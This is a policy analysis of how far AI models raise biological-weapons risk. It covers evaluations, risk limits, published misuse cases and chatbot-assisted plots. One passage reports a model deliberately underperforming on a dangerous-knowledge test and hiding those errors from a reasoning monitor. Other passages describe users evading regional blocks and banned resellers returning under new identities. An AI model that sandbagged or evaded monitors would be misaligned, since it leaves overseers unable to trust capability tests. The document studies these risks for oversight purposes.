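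No test of a model can measure intent. If graduates' intent rate is at the low end of Righetti's interval, the same ten-point gain among graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. At the high end, it adds about 3 points. This hundredfold range would remain even after a perfect trial. Better tests of models are worth having, but beyond a certain point, research on would-be attackers would improve a developer's risk estimate more than another benchmark would.

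The thresholds in use at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't specify an effort distribution either. The companies may well make assumptions about attackers' persistence when they model threats, but outsiders can't compare those assumptions with the record of past plots unless the companies publish them.

### The dispute over what the tests show

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues argued that the evidence for increased risk was thin because existing studies were early, often speculative and limited in method. They concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk. This view reflects the objection that answering benchmark questions about laboratory work does not show an ability to do it.

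The 2024 assessment's description of what models know is out of date. Current models score nearly three times as high as expert virologists on questions that virologists wrote to be difficult. Test-taking tricks don't seem to explain the high scores, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both SecureBio's original virology test and a second version built to resist shortcuts.

The objection about laboratory work has held up better. Models that had already passed the virology test produced no significant gain among Active Site's novices in mid-2025. OpenAI concedes part of the point in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, which argues that benchmarks built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, including failed experiments and conflicting observations. Its new benchmark has 100 tasks in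 which an agent interprets raw data. These tasks are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions, but a person still has to produce the data.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey made the opposite criticism in a 2025 RAND paper. They argued that safety assessments understate the risk by assuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and by using benchmarks that don't account for how much AI could help people who are already skilled. As evidence, they cited people without formal training who had completed difficult and dangerous technical projects alone. They also reported that models from 2024 could accurately put the necessary knowledge into words.

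The usual reply is that accurate information is not enough to succeed. Active Site's trial supports this for novices, but it recruited no skilled people and so provides no evidence about them. A few individual successes also reveal little about how often people succeed, because nobody counts the failures. They do show that the rate is above zero, and in a population of 20 million graduates, a rate of one in a thousand would be 20,000 people.

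Tests can also underestimate a model's capability for technical reasons. Attackers may find better ways of using a model than its developer did, so OpenAI treats its scores as lower bounds. A more unusual possibility is that a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI did not report Astra underperforming without instruction in its biology tests. But a 16-point drop is large enough to put a model below a threshold it would otherwise have passed, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert underperformance reliably.

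The criticism that tests overstate risk is strongest for novices, and the RAND criticism for people with training. The gap in testing for trained people looks more serious at the end of 2026. Developers have laboratory evidence on novices, though it is dated, but their tests for the expert threshold mostly involve a model working alone. Anthropic already believes that an unprotected model could give significant help to well-resourced actors, and no published laboratory trial has measured how much.

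### Fixed limits on risk

Some researchers would prefer to set limits on risk directly. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They also argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the limits, since the public bears the risk.

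Righetti's model can convert a limit on epidemic risk into a limit on how much an AI system may raise graduates' laboratory success rate. At his central values, each percentage point of extra success adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If a regulator allowed a system to add at most 0.1 percentage points to that chance, the permitted gain in success would be about 3.2 points. It would range from 0.3 points if graduates' intent rate were at the top of his interval to 32 points if it were at the bottom.

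These gains would also be hard to test for. If the starting rate were 1%, a trial would need about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.2 points, and more than 17,000 in each group to detect a gain of 0.3 points. No developer could run a trial that large. A cautious regulator who assumed a high intent rate would therefore set a limit that nobody could verify, and would have to rely on benchmarks and expert judgement instead.

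The limit could apply to each new model or to the total across models. A separate limit for each model would let the total grow with every release. Limiting the total, measured from a fixed year, would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which developer may use what remains.

Even an unenforceable limit would make developers publish more of their reasoning. To claim that a model stays below 0.1 points, a company would have to state how many people it thinks would try, how long they would persist and how often they would succeed.

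## What has been seen in the use of deployed AI systems

Tests and trials measure what an AI model could do for a would-be attacker. The companies that run the models can see what people ask of them, but until 2026 they had published almost nothing about requests involving biology. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases of biological research that the company found concerning. Anthropic knows of no private company that had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

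### Five cases of biological research

In all five cases, people in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models had found ways around that restriction. Three cases concerned viruses, two concerned toxins or venoms, and all five were dual-use.

| Case | Users | Help from Claude | Effect of the biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Virus research planned at a military institute | Virologists, through a reseller serving dozens of researchers | Later, editing of research write-ups | Blocked the original grant application |
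| 2. Virus research | One researcher, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Planning, data analysis and editing | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3. Virus research at a state-associated laboratory | One customer of a reseller with more than a dozen | A complete grant application in about an hour | None |
| 4. Venom research | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Data work and software | Little |
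| 5. Toxin research | A researcher in a national programme | Computational design and progress reports | Little |

Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm, so it withheld the names of their countries and institutions. Its suspicions were based on context, such as the military institute in the first case and the fifth researcher's request that Claude keep the progress reports vague about what the work involved. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the New York Times that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

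Anthropic also argues that an openly stated wish to do harm usually points to an unsophisticated actor, and that scientists in a secret weapons programme may not know its purpose. Both points are reasonable, and they imply that a chat history alone can rarely show whether a user is helping to build a weapon. If innocent scientists and weapons scientists would write the same messages, reading more messages won't distinguish them.

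The company banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case it also informed government authorities and other AI developers. The reseller returned within days under new identities and began using another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Some coverage gave the safeguards too much credit. According to a subheading in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the company blocked five concerning chats, but in the last three cases the work went ahead with little or no interference until Anthropic found the accounts. This was by design for the toxin and venom research, because the filter is meant to keep known weapons out of novices' reach, and these were trained people working on new compounds.

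### What the cases say about potential attackers

The five cases involve experts backed by institutions. Righetti's model covers only lone actors, so it excludes these experts, and the cases give no reason to change his estimate of how many novices could succeed.

These cases also show that scientists used AI, but not that it gave them uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved with other tools. Anthropic estimates that the help in the second case was limited and mostly clerical, which is consistent with the weak models involved. In the third case, Claude wrote a whole application in an hour, including the hypothesis and the study design, but this may have saved only a small share of the project's total time. If writing an application normally takes a month and the research takes three years, cutting the month to an hour shortens the project by less than 3%.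 The gain would be larger if Claude's study design was better than the scientist's own, but readers can't tell from the published account whether it was.

None of the five cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases provide little evidence of how much those models would help an expert.

The absence of novices from the list is only weak evidence that there are none, because Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical. A lone novice with an ordinary account in a supported country would not trigger any of the regional access checks. They might trigger the biological filter, but the report gives no count of the people that filter stopped.

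The nearest thing to a count comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Multiplying by twelve would not give a yearly figure, because research projects last for years and many would appear again the next month.

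### Early warning or ordinary science

Two former US officials who read the report before publication saw it as a warning. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, called the cases "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable, and Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about its models' most advanced biological abilities.

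Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in various parts of the world, so there are ordinary reasons to study them, and the US military funds research on infectious diseases too. To judge a case, he would want to see the scientist's publication record, the institution's funding and affiliations, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. A second expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers who wanted the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

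Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the users' efforts to hide. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme. But everyone who uses Claude from a blocked region has got around the block, so doing so is not enough to tell a weapons scientist from a cancer researcher. Requests for vague descriptions of the work are better evidence, since most researchers don't need them, although confidentiality rules could also explain them.

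Koblentz has the stronger case on intent, and Weber's description of the users as weapons developers goes further than Anthropic's own evidence. The cases support a narrower warning that skilled people with institutional backing can get access to American models despite the restrictions, and can regain it soon after a ban. A state that did have a weapons programme could presumably do the same.

### Questions put to ChatGPT

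The best-known information about other users comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in July 2026 that "hundreds" of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Most of the questions were about poisons, according to OpenAI, and specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real.

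These users may be closer to the novices in the risk models, though their education is unknown. Their number is hard to interpret because asking a question takes a minute, while an attempt, as Righetti defines it, takes at least a month. If 300 people asked in one year and 1% of them went on to make an attempt, there would be three attempts, close to the 2.6 a year that Righetti's rates imply worldwide. If 10% did, there would be 30, and his intent rates would look far too low, at least if the attempts involved contagious agents. The published accounts don't indicate which percentage is more realistic.

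Some of the users may have been testing the system. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes the same uncertainty about similar questions put to other companies' chatbots. Banning a user ends the conversation but doesn't show whether the user was only testing. A police inquiry might have established which users, if any, had bought materials or made plans.

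One of OpenAI's regular misuse reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025), says that the company had acted against more than 40 networks since February 2024, for activities such as scams, cyberattacks and covert propaganda. These actors mostly used AI to speed up familiar activities and did not gain new offensive abilities. This pattern fits the five biological cases reasonably well, though cybercrime is a limited guide to biological attacks.

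### Chatbots in recent plots

Court cases provide firmer evidence of intent. In May 2025, a 25-year-old man drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*, he believed that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. Records from an AI chat application show that in January, about 115 days before the attack, he asked about making powerful explosions.

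This case is relevant to the claim that hardly anyone would want an uncontrollable epidemic, because an attacker who thinks non-existence is best has less reason than most to fear one. But this attacker used a conventional bomb against a symbolic target, so the case shows that such beliefs can lead to violence, but not that they lead people to pursue biological weapons.

The chatbot's contribution is also hard to isolate. Prosecutors accused a second man, who shared the bomber's views, of supplying the main chemical and staying with him for two weeks of experiments. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that he had allegedly been buying the chemical since October 2022. A person with supplies and a practical interest in the project may well have mattered more than a chatbot.

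The closest biological case is in India, where police arrested a doctor in November 2025 over an alleged plot to use a toxin. Prosecutors charged him and two others in May 2026 and said that handlers linked to Islamic State had directed the group (News On AIR, 2026). Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) says that he followed detailed instructions from his handler and used search engines and ChatGPT for research. Soon after the arrests, investigators did not know the intended target or how dangerous the product was, according to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*. Because the doctor also had medical training, a human adviser and the internet, it is unclear how far he would have got without ChatGPT. The case is also a poor guide to epidemic risk, because the alleged weapon was a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person.

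In another Indian case, investigators allege that a man they call the "in-house engineer" of an al-Qaeda offshoot used ChatGPT to research explosives before a car bombing that killed 11 people (Small Wars Journal, *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual*, 2026). He too seems to have had practical skills already.

Analysts who keep a database of such plots saw a notable rise during 2025 in the use of AI for planning and preparation (Small Wars Journal, 2025). The German broadcaster DW lists cases in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. Part of the rise must come from the wider use of chatbots. If the number of people who use them doubles in a year, the number of plotters who use them will also about double, even if the number of plots stays the same and chatbots make no difference to the outcome.

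### What usage records could show about persistence

Would-be attackers who give up early rarely appear in court files or terrorism databases, but they may leave a chat history. That history could show when they first asked about an attack, how often they returned and what problem they were working on when they stopped. With enough histories, an AI company could estimate the effort distribution directly. It could also check whether people who got useful answers kept trying longer, which would test the assumption that AI doesn't change how long people persist.

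A few cases outside biology show what such records can contain. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. A test launch appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining an attack plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. However, a chat history can start well after the plot does. In the Palm Springs case, the chat records begin in January 2025, more than two years after the alleged purchases began.

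To calculate a rate from such histories, a company would first have to know which users intended harm. Suppose a million people a year ask a model about dangerous biology, and ten of them are would-be attackers. If monitoring flags all ten and one in a thousand of the others, the company has about 1,010 flagged users, of whom about 1% are would-be attackers. The average time that flagged users kept going would therefore mostly reflect the behavior of scientists, students and curious people. The researcher in Anthropic's second case sent thousands of messages over several weeks, but this isn't evidence of how long a lone attacker would keep going, because the researcher was a scientist doing a job.

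Bans also make it hard to tell how long users would have kept trying, as arrests do in the record of past plots. Suppose 100 would-be attackers have all been active for a month. During the second month, the company bans 40, another 30 stop by themselves, and 30 remain active. Without the bans, the share lasting two months could have been anywhere from 30%, if all the banned users would have quit, to 70%, if all would have continued. Righetti's range for the share who remain after each doubling of time is 35% to 70%, so these data would hardly narrow it.

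People who return under a new name distort the figures further. Someone who works for six months using three accounts in turn looks like three people who each gave up after two months.

Users also switch between companies' chatbots or use several at once. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes interviews by the researcher Antonia Jülich with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which used at least six rival chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company therefore sees only part of what such users do, and cannot tell whether someone who stops using its chatbot has given up or switched to another.

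Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where nobody monitors its use. One of the military researchers in Anthropic's report, working on electronic warfare, already ran a private model alongside Claude. The most determined users matter most, and they have the most reason to switch models when a chatbot refuses to help, so company records probably understate their persistence more than that of other users. Stronger safeguards would make the records less accurate by driving more of these determined users away.

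Companies could still publish more useful figures, such as a regular count of flagged users, how long each stayed active, and whether a ban ended the activity. These would show changes from year to year if the method of flagging stayed the same. At present companies decide what to release, and they select striking cases. CybersecAsia reports that no US federal law requires them to report users' questions about weapons. A bill introduced in June 2026 would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. That would bring more serious cases to light, but estimating persistence also requires records of people who lost interest after two weeks, whose activity would rarely count as an incident.
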